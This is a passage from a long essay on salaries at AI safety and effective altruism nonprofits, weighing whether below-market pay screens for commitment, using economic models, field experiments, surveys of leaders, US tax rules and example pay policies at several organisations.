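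### The argument and the salaries it was about

The argument runs as follows:

1. Committed people accept lower pay more readily than others do.
2. Employers can't observe commitment directly.
3. Uncommitted staff do harm that is hard to correct.
4. Therefore, paying below the market improves the staff.

*The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* (Ozden, 2022) gives the fullest version of this argument. Ozden spent two and a half years in grassroots campaigning on about £800 a month, less than the British minimum wage, because the work seemed so important. He doubted that recruiters could distinguish a candidate who rates seven out of ten for altruism from one who rates eight, and he expected such differences to add up across a community. In a small organisation, nearly everyone makes decisions that shape the work. A less committed researcher might pick questions because they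 are interesting rather than useful, and a less committed operations manager might hire similar people. Ozden once saw two people disrupt the work of ten so badly that some of the best performers almost left.

He worried about organisations that regularly paid more than $150,000, or more than 120% of market pay, and not about salaries of around $80,000. He suggested, among other things, paying at most 80% of market pay, with the percentage falling as market pay rises, so that someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might get $120,000. He thought pay should always cover the material needs of staff and their dependants. He called the argument quite speculative, and acknowledged that people who expect dangerous AI very soon might reasonably accept less committed colleagues.

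By this standard, several safety nonprofits now overpay. METR's lowest advertised salary for technical staff, about $286,000, is nearly double the $150,000 that worried Ozden. FAR.AI is closer to his scale, since its $200,000 midpoint for a senior research engineer is about 40% of what a staff engineer earns at Google.

The exception for material needs is hard to apply. In the earlier example, a single renter needed £56,300 and a parent needed £92,100 to do the same job. A commenter told Ozden that American employers generally aren't allowed to consider family circumstances when they set pay. The rules vary by place, but an employer who has to pay both candidates the same must either offer both what the parent needs or lose the parent.

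*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* adds that competition between these organisations drives up pay. Their staff also get meaningful work, like-minded colleagues and status in the community, so many of them would accept less than market pay, and even market pay is more than they need. One organisation can attract better staff by outbidding the others, but when they all do so, they pay more for the same people. Small budgets and a social norm of sacrifice used to prevent this. In the comments, Liddell Grainger gave the example of an office manager post in New York at $85,000 to $100,000, when the typical figure on the pay website Glassdoor was about $55,000. A reply pointed out that Google pays its office managers around $85,000, and that this post involved setting up a new office without much local help.

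The post's preferred remedy was for grantmakers, or the organisations themselves, to agree on a salary formula. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety replied that courts would very likely treat such an agreement as illegal whatever its effects. The lawyer added that funders might run less risk by capping salaries at the organisations they fund. The legal risk makes low pay harder to use as a filter, because a nonprofit that cuts salaries on its own may lose its committed staff to one that doesn't.

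### How a low salary could screen applicants

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, by Besley and Ghatak, models why organisations with a mission can pay less. In the model, a worker who cares about a project works hard even without a bonus. If the worker has poor alternatives, the best bonus is half the difference between the value the employer puts on success and the value the worker does, or zero if the worker values success at least as much as the employer. If the worker has good offers elsewhere, those offers determine the bonus, minus a discount for motivation.

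Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see what each worker cares about. In their model, hiring well-matched people lets an employer pay less, but low pay does not help the employer find them. They also warn that organisations full of like-minded staff can become resistant to change.

Delfgaauw and Dur (2005), in *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation*, take the case in which motivation is hidden. Their model works in four steps:

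1. People who value the mission will do the job for less money, so the lowest salary a worker would accept falls as motivation rises.
2. The employer advertises one salary, and only some potential applicants see the advert. Those who find the salary acceptable apply.
3. The employer can't tell the applicants apart, so it picks one at random.
4. A higher salary makes the vacancy easier to fill, but it costs more and brings less motivated people into the pool.

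Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are equally skilled and could each earn $200,000 elsewhere. To work for a particular nonprofit, Ana would give up $80,000 a year, Ben $50,000 and Cleo $10,000. Because motivated people work harder and choose better projects, a year of Ana's work is worth $1 million to the nonprofit, Ben's $700,000 and Cleo's $500,000. Each has a 50% chance of seeing the advert, and applying costs nothing. The table shows the nonprofit's expected gain, which is the value of the work minus the salary, averaged over all possible outcomes, including those where the post stays empty.

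| Salary | Who would apply | Chance of filling the post | Expected gain if motivation is hidden | Expected gain if motivation is visible |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $120,000 | Ana | 50% | $440,000 | $440,000 |
| $150,000 | Ana and Ben | 75% | $525,000 | $562,500 |
| $190,000 | Ana, Ben and Cleo | 88% | $475,000 | $571,000 |

If the nonprofit can't tell how motivated applicants are, it does best by offering $150,000. At $190,000 it would fill the post more often, but Cleo would be as likely to get the job as Ana. The lowest salary is the worst of the three, because half the time nobody applies. If the nonprofit could tell how motivated each applicant was, it would choose Ana whenever she applied, and the best salary would be $190,000. In this example, the nonprofit should therefore pay $40,000 less only while it can't judge applicants' commitment.

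The result also depends on how much motivation improves the work. If all three did work worth $700,000 a year, $190,000 would be the best salary even if the employer couldn't tell how motivated each person was.

Delfgaauw and Dur found that the selection effect also disappears if applicants can credibly show how motivated they are. Applicants will only do so if the employer has committed to a minimum salary. Otherwise a motivated applicant can expect the employer to offer the least she would accept, which doesn't make up for the effort of applying, so in the model nobody applies. Applying for AI safety jobs can take a lot of effort, as it did for the senior candidate who went through eight stages over eight months. A nonprofit that wants committed applicants therefore has good reason to publish its minimum salary rather than ask each person what they would accept.

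Delfgaauw and Dur acknowledge that the case for low pay is weaker if other employers offer the same kind of satisfaction. An engineer who cares about AI safety can apply to METR, Redwood, FAR.AI or the safety team at a frontier lab. If another nonprofit with an equally good mission offered Ana $180,000, she would turn down $120,000 however motivated she was. An employer with few rivals has more freedom to pay less, and LawAI may be in that position when hiring lawyers.

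### Who turns down low pay

People also turn down low salaries for reasons unrelated to commitment. One reply to the post on overpaid jobs noted that parents, spouses and children can provide money or need it, which makes low pay an imperfect filter. Another commenter told Ozden about people in the movement who support children, ageing parents, a disabled spouse or a spouse whose visa doesn't allow them to work. A third wanted to afford a house and a family while spending nearly every waking hour on the movement's causes. They saw the enthusiasm for sacrifice as a bias against people over 25, and thought this bias largely explained why the movement had so few experienced managers and entrepreneurs.

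Lower pay can raise the average commitment of applicants while reducing the number of committed ones. Suppose 200 suitable candidates, half of them committed, would all take a job at market pay. At a lower salary, 50 of the committed candidates drop out because they couldn't pay for their mortgage or childcare. Among the uncommitted, 80 drop out, and the other 20 stay because they are young, have a well-paid partner or just like the work. The committed share rises from 50% to 71%, as Ozden would predict, but the employer has lost half of its committed candidates. Those lost are mostly people with families, who are also likely to have the most experience. The loss may not matter for a junior post with 50 good candidates left, but it matters a great deal when hiring a chief operating officer, because only a handful of committed people could do that job even at market pay.

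Some able and committed people have better offers. One of Ozden's critics thought that a fair number of dedicated effective altruists would take great care over research and hiring but wouldn't work for a low salary. But many people from ordinary charities would accept the salary without caring much about the movement's principles. *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* describes a hypothetical in which the Centre for Effective Altruism fills an important post only from people who pledge to donate everything they earn above a modest amount. The rule would produce committed candidates but would be foolish if the best person for the job couldn't or wouldn't make the pledge.

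Accepting a salary is evidence of commitment only if the person gives something up. A graduate who takes $100,000 when her next best offer is $90,000 has shown nothing about her motives. A senior associate who leaves $595,000 at Milbank for $150,000 at LawAI gives up $445,000 a year, unless she was about to leave the firm anyway. If LawAI paid her $200,000, she would still give up $395,000, and probably few people would do that without caring about the work. An employer can therefore pay former law partners and bank directors far more than graduates and still learn more about their commitment when they accept.

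The argument that lower pay selects committed staff doesn't apply where nonprofits pay market rates. A senior engineer at Google would get a small raise by moving to METR at the midpoint of its range for technical staff, so METR can't infer much about commitment from an accepted offer and has to judge it in other ways.

### Generosity is a poor guide to judgment

Nonprofits in the movement want staff who think carefully about where their effort will do the most good, and generous people don't always do this. A team led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola measured two traits in the general public. Expansive altruism is the willingness to give up resources for other people, including distant strangers. Effectiveness focus is the willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping. The correlation between them was about 0.24. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone in the more generous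 half of the population has a 58% chance of being in the more effectiveness-focused half, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated.

One of the researchers raised this finding with Ozden and suggested that recruiters should test directly for traits such as open-mindedness about which cause to work on. Ozden accepted that willingness to work for less is probably a better sign of generosity than of a focus on effectiveness.

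Another commenter thought that little could be concluded from the figure. By the standards of personality psychology, 0.24 is a fairly large correlation. The team had also chosen its survey questions partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have raised or lowered the correlation. A similar measure of generosity towards strangers had a correlation of 0.39 with effectiveness focus, which would raise the 58% to about 63%. Applicants for jobs in the movement may differ from the general public, but on either figure an employer who used low pay to find people with good judgment would be wrong very often.

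### Judging commitment, and the harm when it is missing

Employers have other evidence of commitment, but some of it is easy to fake. As the movement becomes better known, applicants can learn what its members say and repeat it in interviews, which one commenter saw as a reason to treat willingness to accept lower pay as useful extra evidence. Several years of donations, or a year of evening projects alongside a demanding job, would be harder to fake than interview answers, and experienced applicants have had more time to build such a record. Holmes kept his job in finance while he explored AI safety work for 18 months, which probably showed MATS more about his motives than accepting a lower salary would have.

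Uncommitted employees can probably do the most harm if they choose research questions, award grants or have skills that AI companies want. In the discussion below *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), a communications specialist described a common worry that MATS gives very capable researchers skills they will then take to a company such as xAI. The specialist saw little such risk from a web designer or a personnel manager, yet employers also expect these applicants to prove their dedication.

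Committed people can do lasting harm too. The researcher who criticised Ozden's argument thought people who fool themselves about the value of their own projects were a bigger problem than people who fake their motives, and saw little reason to expect low pay to keep the first group out. A dedicated but incompetent finance director could also do more damage than a competent one who sees the post as just a job.

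### Three field experiments

Some of the best evidence on selection comes from experiments in which economists varied what real job adverts offered. Each experiment randomly assigned the versions to different areas, so differences between the places can't explain differences between the applicants.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme hiring about 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. Of 106 recruitment sites, some advertised 5,000 pesos a month and the others 3,750, roughly $400 and $300 at the time. More than 2,000 applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher wage attracted people with higher IQ scores and better-paid previous jobs. People offered the higher wage were also about 15 percentage points more likely to end up in the post.

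According to the summary in *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation* (Barigozzi and Raggi, 2013), the higher wage in the Mexican study didn't attract less motivated people. The study measured motivation with a standard questionnaire on attitudes to public service. Applicants at the higher wage were also more willing to cooperate and did more to help others.

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, got a less encouraging result in Uganda. The development organisation BRAC was recruiting health promoters in 315 villages to give families health advice and earn money by selling them health products. Nobody knew exactly how much a promoter would earn, so Deserranno could truthfully advertise the lowest earnings BRAC expected in some villages, the average in others and the highest in the rest. The actual terms were the same everywhere.

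The higher figures attracted more applicants and made the posts easier to fill. But the figures also led people to think the job did less for the community, and fewer of the most socially motivated people applied. Those people tended to perform better and stay longer when hired, so BRAC lost some of its best potential promoters because of the higher figures.

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera, Davenport and Lee, 2020) reports an experiment run with the Zambian government, which was creating a new type of community health worker. Recruitment posters emphasised career prospects in some of the 48 districts and service to the community in the rest. Once hired, all the workers had the same pay and prospects, so any difference in performance came from who had applied and who had been chosen.

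The career posters attracted applicants who cared less about helping others on average, but this difference appeared only among the less talented. The most talented were as socially motivated as those who answered the community posters, and selection panels mostly hired talented applicants. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25%.

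### Why the results differ

The Mexican experiment raised the wage itself, the Ugandan one changed only what applicants believed they would earn, and the Zambian one left pay unchanged and advertised promotion. Ugandan applicants had never seen this job before and knew that it involved selling, so a high earnings figure could easily make it look like a business. A salary from the Mexican government probably didn't raise the same suspicion.

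Some effective altruists may interpret salaries much as the Ugandan villagers did. A commenter on the overpaid jobs post admitted assuming that a very well-paid job would be easy to fill, and so preferring less established employers. Another replied that the salary might be high because the job was hard to fill.

The hiring process also matters. The career posters in Zambia attracted applicants who were less socially motivated on average, which on its own would have suggested that the posters did harm. The posters still helped because the panels could identify talent, and the talented applicants happened to be motivated as well.

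Barigozzi and Raggi offer a more general explanation, using a model in which employers can't observe skill or motivation and skilled people earn more elsewhere. In the model, the effect of higher pay depends on how quickly outside pay rises with skill and whether skilled people tend to be more motivated. Suppose they are, and a skilled worker would give up $100,000 a year for the mission while a less skilled one would give up $20,000.

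If the skilled worker could earn $400,000 elsewhere and the less skilled one $200,000, they would accept $300,000 and $180,000 from a nonprofit. A nonprofit that pays $200,000 would get only the less skilled worker, and raising the salary to $300,000 would attract the more skilled and more motivated one. If the skilled worker could instead earn only $220,000 elsewhere, she would accept $120,000. A nonprofit that pays $120,000 would then get only her, and raising the salary to $180,000 would add someone less skilled and less motivated. When skill and motivation are unrelated, higher pay brings more skill and less motivation, as most people expect.

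Research on politicians also points in both directions. Barigozzi and Raggi cite work showing that Italian legislators' real income grew by 3.8% a year between 1985 and 2004, while new members became less educated. The evidence is observational, and Italian politics changed a great deal in those years for other reasons. In Italian local government, however, higher pay attracted better-educated candidates between 1993 and 2001.

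Pay outside AI safety rises steeply with skill in the professions where people take the largest pay cuts to move into the field. At Google, median pay nearly doubles between a senior engineer and an engineer two grades higher. A nonprofit with a low salary will therefore tend to lose the most skilled engineers first, and raising the salary should attract more of them. The effect on commitment depends on whether skilled engineers care more about AI safety than others do, which none of these studies measured.

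All three experiments involved jobs that paid a few hundred dollars a month or less, in places where the alternatives were also badly paid. The two Mexican wages were only a third apart, and applicants didn't have to give up three quarters of their income. The experiments count against the idea that higher pay must reduce motivation, but they can't show what happens when LawAI offers a corporate lawyer $200,000 instead of $150,000.

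The Ugandan result is most relevant to new nonprofits that applicants know little about. A graduate might wonder why a small charity pays so much, but an engineer who earns $505,000 is unlikely to find $250,000 suspicious. Employers can perhaps learn the most from Zambia, where attracting a wide pool of applicants and then choosing carefully worked well. But a health worker's results show up within months, in visits made and children's weight, while it can take years to find out whether a researcher chose the right question.

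### Obstacles as a filter

Getting into AI safety also tests commitment before anyone discusses salary. Many applicants spend months on courses, volunteering and networking, often without pay. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that thirteen experienced professionals described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. In 2026, people in the field debated whether these obstacles do any good.

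The proposal described earlier, to recruit mid-career professionals through a weekend workshop and a transition grant, called it unreasonable to expect established people to quit their jobs and take a massive pay cut for a three-month fellowship with no promise of work afterwards. A commenter wondered whether these demands might be good, because they filter for people who are really committed. The commenter conceded that family obligations would block some committed people, but still thought the field underrated such filters.

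The proposal's author replied that changing careers is a big decision even with help, so a respected professional who didn't care about the field would have no reason to move. This argument is convincing for a lawyer facing a 75% pay cut, but less so for an engineer who would get a raise.

In June 2026, Marais's account started another exchange. Marais, a freelance web designer, had spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, treating her paid work as a side project. She had promising leads but no confirmed paid work in the field. Karen Maria Alston, who was also trying to enter the field, asked whether it was unintentionally selecting people who could afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute the most. Marais agreed that it was selecting for people who can withstand uncertainty, but wondered whether this was partly appropriate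 in a field that depends on a few donors.

She has a point, since a researcher whose grant may end next year needs to cope with uncertainty. But savings make that much easier, and an obstacle tests commitment well only if it is about equally hard for equally committed people.

These obstacles also weaken the case for low pay. In Delfgaauw and Dur's model, employers have no reason to use a low salary as a filter once applicants can show their motivation in another way. People who have volunteered for six months have already shown it through considerable sacrifice, so offering them a low salary would mostly reveal which of them can afford to accept it.

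Some commenters on Marais's post suggested cheaper tests. Ben West, who hires generalists, doubted the common advice to write publicly about AI safety and preferred applicants to show they had succeeded at the kind of work they were applying for. Mark Aiken proposed that organisations offer outsiders short projects, such as reviewing legal templates or improving a hiring process. The organisation would get something useful, and both sides could see whether they suited each other. If the work were paid and small enough to do in the evenings, a parent with a mortgage could take part without first quitting their job.

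## The case for market pay and what limits it at nonprofits

Many people in and around AI safety think a nonprofit that can't fill a job should do what a company would do and offer more money. The essay on the effective altruism labour market mentioned in the last section makes this case with standard supply and demand:

1. A good hire is worth far more to the organisation than the salary.
2. Pay held below the market leaves too few suitable people willing to take the job.
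3. So a nonprofit that is short of talent should pay more.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that raising pay would attract enough good people to justify the cost. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

### Why low pay hits senior posts hardest

Each increase in pay brings in people whose other options were slightly better. Those with the best options are the last to join, and they tend to be the most experienced. They are also more likely to have mortgages and dependants and, according to the essay, probably care less than younger people about the status of belonging to the movement. An employer can therefore turn away hundreds of applicants for a junior post and still find nobody suitable to run its operations.

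By the essay's definition, an organisation is "talent constrained" only if it can't hire the people it needs despite offering competitive pay. Many nonprofits that complain of a talent shortage may therefore just be paying too little. The essay doesn't call for matching company salaries exactly. It suggests offering about $100,000 to a candidate who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 at a company. Its advice is much less certain for someone who could earn $1 million.

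*Considerations on Compensation*, by a software engineer who donates to the field, argues that engineers who leave these nonprofits may struggle to return to their old pay, a loss that salary comparisons leave out. Most engineering work at the nonprofits does little for a later career in technology. For example, an engineer who leaves a $400,000 job for one at $280,000 and stays three years gives up $360,000. If she can then earn only $340,000 at a company, she loses another $600,000 over the next ten years. Research groups that train large AI models are an exception, because technology companies value that experience.

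### The value leaders put on their hires

Several surveys have asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to put a monetary value on their staff. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) asked how much compensation they would need if a typical recent hire had been unavailable to anyone for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) repeated the question with slightly different wording. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a leaders' meeting about filling a typical vacancy.

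| Year | What the organisation would lose | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | A recent hire for three years (median) | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2018 | A recent hire for three years (median) | $450,000 | $3,000,000 |
| 2024 | Any hire for the vacancy (mean) | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| 2024 | Its first choice, hiring the second instead (mean) | $88,737 | $455,278 |

The 2024 questions were different from the earlier ones, so the figures don't show that hires became less valuable. The figures also aren't specific to AI safety, because the meeting was mainly for groups that build the wider movement.

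Leaders disagreed widely about how much a senior hire was worth. In 2018, nine of the 27 who gave a figure said $10 million or more, while a tenth said $380,000 or less. In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours thought mistakes were probably inflating the answers, most of which people gave after a couple of minutes' thought. An organisation that raises money easily may also give a high figure because it has little use for another donation. Keeping someone already trained also saves the cost of finding a replacement. 80,000 Hours advised people not to rely on the numbers when choosing a career.

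Large differences between candidates are still plausible. In an example from the same article, every hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time each year. One candidate produces work worth $150,000 and another $110,000. After subtracting the manager's time, the first is worth $50,000 and the second $10,000, so 36% more output makes the first candidate five times as valuable.

The gap between first and second choice is the most useful figure for setting pay, because it is the most an employer should add to secure its favourite. If the first choice for a senior post wants $100,000 a year more than the second, the extra pay comes to $300,000 over three years, which is below the $455,278 average, and $500,000 over five years, which is above it. A few very high answers also pull the average above what a typical leader would pay.

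The ratio between leaders' valuations of senior and junior staff is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, since a leader who overvalues one group is likely to overvalue the other too. In 2024, the median leader valued senior hires four to five times as highly as junior ones. Rethink Priorities suspected that the ratio between senior and junior salaries is smaller at many organisations, which would mean they underpay senior people relative to junior ones.

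### Would higher pay bring enough people?

Someone who hired for the career charity behind the 2017 and 2018 surveys made the main objection in an online discussion. He thought that many organisations already paid well and that the most committed people weren't especially motivated by money. He guessed that doubling salaries might enlarge the talent pool by only about 10%.

Suppose a group of nonprofits employs 100 people at $100,000 each, for a payroll of $10 million. If they double everyone's pay and gain 10 people, the payroll rises to 110 × $200,000, or $22 million. The extra $12 million a year is $1.2 million for each added person. Only $2 million of it goes to the new hires, and the other $10 million pays for raises for existing staff.

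If *w* is the old salary, *r* the raise and *g* the growth in staff, both as fractions, then

yearly cost per added person = *w* × (1 + *r* + *r*/*g*)

The table applies this to other guesses, still starting from $100,000.

| Raise for everyone | Growth in staff | Yearly cost per added person |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% | $1,200,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $650,000 |
| 20% | 10% | $320,000 |
| 100% | 50% | $400,000 |

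One leader in the 2017 survey expected something close to the second row, guessing that 50% higher salaries would increase hiring by about 10%.

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on the value of a hire. Spread over three years, the 2018 survey medians come to $1 million a year for a senior hire and $150,000 for a junior one. If leaders had already subtracted the $100,000 salary, the work itself was worth $1.1 million and $250,000. Doubling pay to gain 10% more senior staff would then cost slightly more than the added work was worth, while the other raises in the table would easily pay for themselves. None of the raises would pay for itself with junior staff. The case for higher pay is therefore much stronger for the experienced people who are hardest to recruit in this field, even if the survey values are several times too high for junior staff and only somewhat too high for senior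 staff.

Critics of the 10% guess argued that if nine in ten people in the movement didn't care whether they earned $50,000 or $200,000, most of its software engineers and consultants would give away more than half their income, and far fewer do. People that indifferent to money would also donate much of any raise. If the existing staff gave back three quarters of their extra $10 million, the cost per added person would fall from $1.2 million to $450,000. The objection to higher pay therefore depends on people ignoring money when they choose a job but keeping it when they get a raise. Some people are like that, but probably not nine in ten.

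The man who made the objection replied that salary had decided fewer than a fifth of candidates' choices between his organisation and others. But he was describing people who had applied, so his experience would leave out anyone who saw the salary, thought about their mortgage and didn't apply.

AIM, which helps people start charities in fields such as global health and animal welfare, lost its preferred candidate at least three times in 18 months over a salary gap of about £5,000 a year. Salary was also the most common reason that promising people gave for turning down its approaches. Until 2026, AIM paid nearly everyone between £42,000 and £55,000, so a small raise may have made more difference to its hiring than it would at a nonprofit like METR.

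Nonprofits could also raise pay only for scarce roles, which would lower the total bill but not necessarily improve the return. If 10 of the 100 staff are senior engineers, doubling their pay to gain one more still costs $1.2 million. The targeted raise is a better deal only if engineers respond more strongly to pay than other staff or are worth more. If doubling their pay brought in five more engineers, each would cost $400,000.

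Higher pay can't quickly produce more experienced people, though. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work, and found that organisations with money to grow still lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. A higher salary might attract such a person from a company or university, but it might equally attract one from another safety nonprofit, which would leave the field no better staffed.

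### Tax filings, the law and donors

Many American nonprofits have to disclose individual salaries, which companies can usually keep private. Their yearly tax return, Form 990, names their directors, officers and key employees, along with their highest-paid other staff earning above $100,000, and states what each received. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* collects these figures for many AI safety and effective altruism organisations from 2019 to 2023. Pay was generally high, and the most common level in 2023 was around $178,000. Similar-sized organisations paid quite different amounts for equivalent roles, which Kidd attributed mainly to differences in funding.

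British charities publish less. Their accounts generally give the number of employees in each £10,000 band above £60,000, without names.

American law also limits what a charity can pay the people who control it, such as its chief executive, founders and board members. Their pay must be reasonable, which means roughly what similar organisations, including companies, would pay for similar work in similar circumstances. Someone who receives too much owes a 25% tax on the excess, and a further 200% if they don't correct the overpayment in time. Board members who knowingly approve an overpayment can owe tax too.

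The tax authority has to produce evidence that pay was unreasonable if the board followed three steps in setting it. Members with no personal interest in the decision must approve the pay, use data on comparable jobs, and promptly record how they decided. A board that wanted to pay a chief technology officer $400,000 could rely on what companies of a similar size pay for that job, but it couldn't justify $1.4 million for the head of a 20-person charity just because the new head used to earn that as a law partner.

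Most engineers and researchers don't control their employer, so this penalty rarely applies to them, although a charity still can't overpay anyone as a favour. The employer may also owe a separate 21% tax on pay above $1 million. At the salaries most safety nonprofits offer, the law mainly adds paperwork.

Donors can be a tighter limit. The hiring manager who doubted the value of higher pay also worried about publicity, since ordinary staff paid $200,000 in London would earn more than the chief executives of most charities. People had respected the movement partly because its members lived modestly and gave a lot away. One critic thought the risk was small below $250,000. *Considerations on Compensation* argues that a headline about a charity paying engineers $300,000 would sound much like one about $500,000, so a charity already paying $300,000 would do little to protect its reputation by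 stopping there.

A charity that relies on thousands of small donations has more to lose from such a headline than one funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which has told its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries. A policy nonprofit might still worry, because its political opponents can read its tax filings too.

Some donors like to see below-market pay for a different reason. One said that someone who could clearly earn more elsewhere has less incentive to mislead donors about a charity's value, but gave this only about 2% of the weight in a funding decision.

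Many charities would pay more if they could. Starting in December 2018, Animal Charity Evaluators surveyed 20 animal and effective altruism charities. At 65% of them, the respondent thought staff deserved higher pay, and all of these respondents named lack of funding as the main barrier. Charities unhappy with their pay policies may have been less likely to reply.

### Colleagues' pay and the end of the grant

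When 80,000 Hours asked leaders in 2017 what they might do with more money for recruitment, about a third of the published answers raised concerns about the effect on existing staff. A generous offer to a newcomer could make long-serving colleagues resentful, and matching it for everyone would be expensive.

Suppose a nonprofit pays five senior researchers $160,000 each, and its favourite candidate for a sixth post wants $220,000. Paying only her the higher salary costs an extra $60,000 a year. Raising all six salaries to $220,000 costs an extra $360,000 a year, or nearly $1.1 million over three years. That is more than twice the average value leaders put on getting their first choice for a senior post. The nonprofit might sensibly hire its second choice even though it could easily afford the salary its first choice wants.

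Keeping the difference secret is hard when tax filings name the best-paid staff. A separate payment for a scarce skill, like UK AISI's technical allowance, can be easier to defend. A nonprofit could offer a supplement for security skills for two years, then check whether they were still scarce. That would help an employee's family in the short term, but they would be unwise to take out a mortgage that depended on it.

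High salaries also use up a grant sooner. If a nonprofit has $3 million for salaries, it can employ ten people at $150,000 a year for two years or at $200,000 a year for 18 months. Each person earns $300,000 either way, but a parent may prefer the longer job, especially if the nonprofit is likely to win another grant before the money runs out. Salaries are much harder to cut than to raise, so a manager unsure about future funding has good reason to start low.

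### When funders pay more than the charities they fund

Foundations often pay more than the charities that depend on them. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum used the charity evaluator GiveWell as its main example. The writer who started it worried that GiveWell's staff might stay for the salary even when they could do more good elsewhere. She knew of two recent cases in which charities tried to recruit from GiveWell and the Gates Foundation but couldn't match the pay. Matching it would have meant paying a newcomer more than their supervisor and then raising other salaries too.

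A board member of one research charity, who had also been chief economist at another, said top staff were steadily leaving for funders. He blamed funders' looser budgets and charities' fear that large salaries in their tax filings would scare off donors. Another participant added that funders offer more stability, which particularly appeals to mid-career people with children and mortgages.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker defended the foundation's pay, saying that it had begun offering a modest payment to staff who leave voluntarily, partly so that they wouldn't stay just for the money, and that several colleagues had recently left for lower-paid nonprofit jobs. He thought higher pay was generally good for charities. He believed it had reduced workplace harassment in animal advocacy, because employers with more applicants could more easily replace staff who behaved badly.

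Which side is right depends on where the funders' staff come from. A foundation that pays $200,000 for a manager adds someone to the charitable sector if it hires from a technology company, but not if it hires from a charity paying $130,000, which then has to look for a replacement. Hiring from a charity could still be worthwhile in AI safety, where a few dozen grantmakers decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

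Nobody in the discussion had good data on this. One participant looked up the careers of GiveWell's best-paid employees and concluded that many could earn more in finance, law or technology. That suggests high pay helped keep some of them out of the private sector, but it is weak evidence about less senior staff. Funders could provide better data by publishing where employees worked before joining and where they went afterwards. GiveWell compares its pay with that of organisations that do similar work and hire similar people, but its written policy doesn't account for the effect on other charities.

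### Four pay policies for a 45-year-old with dependants

Two people with the same experience can get very different offers because employers set pay by different rules. The table compares four of these rules for a candidate who could earn $505,000 in industry and one who could earn $180,000.

| Rule | Employer | Could earn $505,000 | Could earn $180,000 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Market rate for the new job | MATS | Depends on the job | Depends on the job |
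| 70% of industry pay, up to a cap | Lightcone Infrastructure | $300,000–$353,500 | $126,000 |
| One scale by title | Rethink Priorities | $114,000–$118,000 if senior | $114,000–$118,000 if senior |
| Personal need | AIM | £40,000–£90,000 | £40,000–£90,000 |

When MATS last reviewed its salaries, it compared them with commercial pay data and the tax filings that Kidd collected. A 45-year-old benefits from this kind of market matching if the new job resembles the old one. But a law partner who becomes an operations manager would get the market rate for that role, even if he has a family to support.

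Lightcone Infrastructure runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. *Lightcone is hiring a generalist, a designer, and a campus manager* offers 70% of what a person could earn in industry, with a cap at around $300,000 to $400,000. An earlier advert used the same discount and gave the example of $315,000 for someone who could earn $450,000. This formula suits an engineer whose mortgage grew with her old salary better than it suits someone with modest earning power whose family needs just as much.

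Long hours can be a bigger obstacle for parents. Many of the Lightcone Infrastructure team routinely work 60 hours a week. Someone who leaves a 40-hour job to work those hours for 70% of their old salary earns 53% less per hour, and may have to spend some of the new salary on extra childcare. The usual trial of one to three months would also worry anyone who had to resign from their current job first, though Lightcone says it can negotiate the trial and make a firmer offer.

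Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has published a pay scale that lists $82,500 to $100,500 for researchers and $114,000 to $118,000 for senior researchers. The scale is undated, so salaries may now be higher. Other roles use the same scale. Candidates know roughly what they'll earn before applying, and good negotiators gain little. But the senior level requires five to nine years of relevant research, so twenty years in banking might not count. Some charities have even flatter pay. One charity leader, writing for Animal Charity Evaluators, reported a pay difference of only about 20% between leaders and other staff. A salary that seems generous to a graduate could be too low for an experienced chief operating officer with two children to accept.

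AIM is the only one of the four that asks directly about need. In 2026, it replaced its narrow salary range with one of £40,000 to £90,000 in London, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere. Staff work out a private budget, then request a single salary and give the main reasons, such as dependants, debt or health. AIM doesn't consider seniority or market rates, and it doesn't negotiate or question how staff live if the request fits the policy and AIM can afford it.

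The old range excluded many people. In an April 2026 survey, 47% of AIM's staff said they relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less than they wanted for the long term. Neither of the two Londoners from the earlier example could have met their household minimum on £55,000. Under the new policy, the renter could ask for the £56,300 she needs. The parent, who needs £92,100, would still be £2,100 short before tax, or about £1,200 after tax.

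AIM's average salary rose by about £10,000, and employees' requests stayed well below the ceiling, although outsiders had warned that everyone would ask for the maximum. But those employees had joined when pay was lower, so future recruits may ask for more, as AIM expects.

Needs-based pay has other problems. Animal Charity Evaluators warned that some groups may habitually ask for less than others, and that there is no objective way to decide whether living in an expensive city is a need. One charity in its survey paid some junior staff more than senior staff because the junior staff had student debt. If staff can see each other's salaries, they may also guess at private matters such as illness or debt. AIM asked lawyers to review its policy before adopting it, and an employer elsewhere would need to check its local rules on equal pay and discrimination.

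Candidates can ask how an employer sets pay before they name a figure. Evidence of a high outside offer should raise the salary at Lightcone but would make no difference at AIM, where nursery costs would affect pay instead.

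## How frontier-lab pay changed the choice after 2022

The best outside offer for an experienced engineer now often comes from a frontier lab. Some lab jobs are in AI safety, so moving into the field can bring a large raise. But the same offers make nonprofit salaries look smaller, even at nonprofits that have increased their pay.

### Salaries grew, and shares grew much faster

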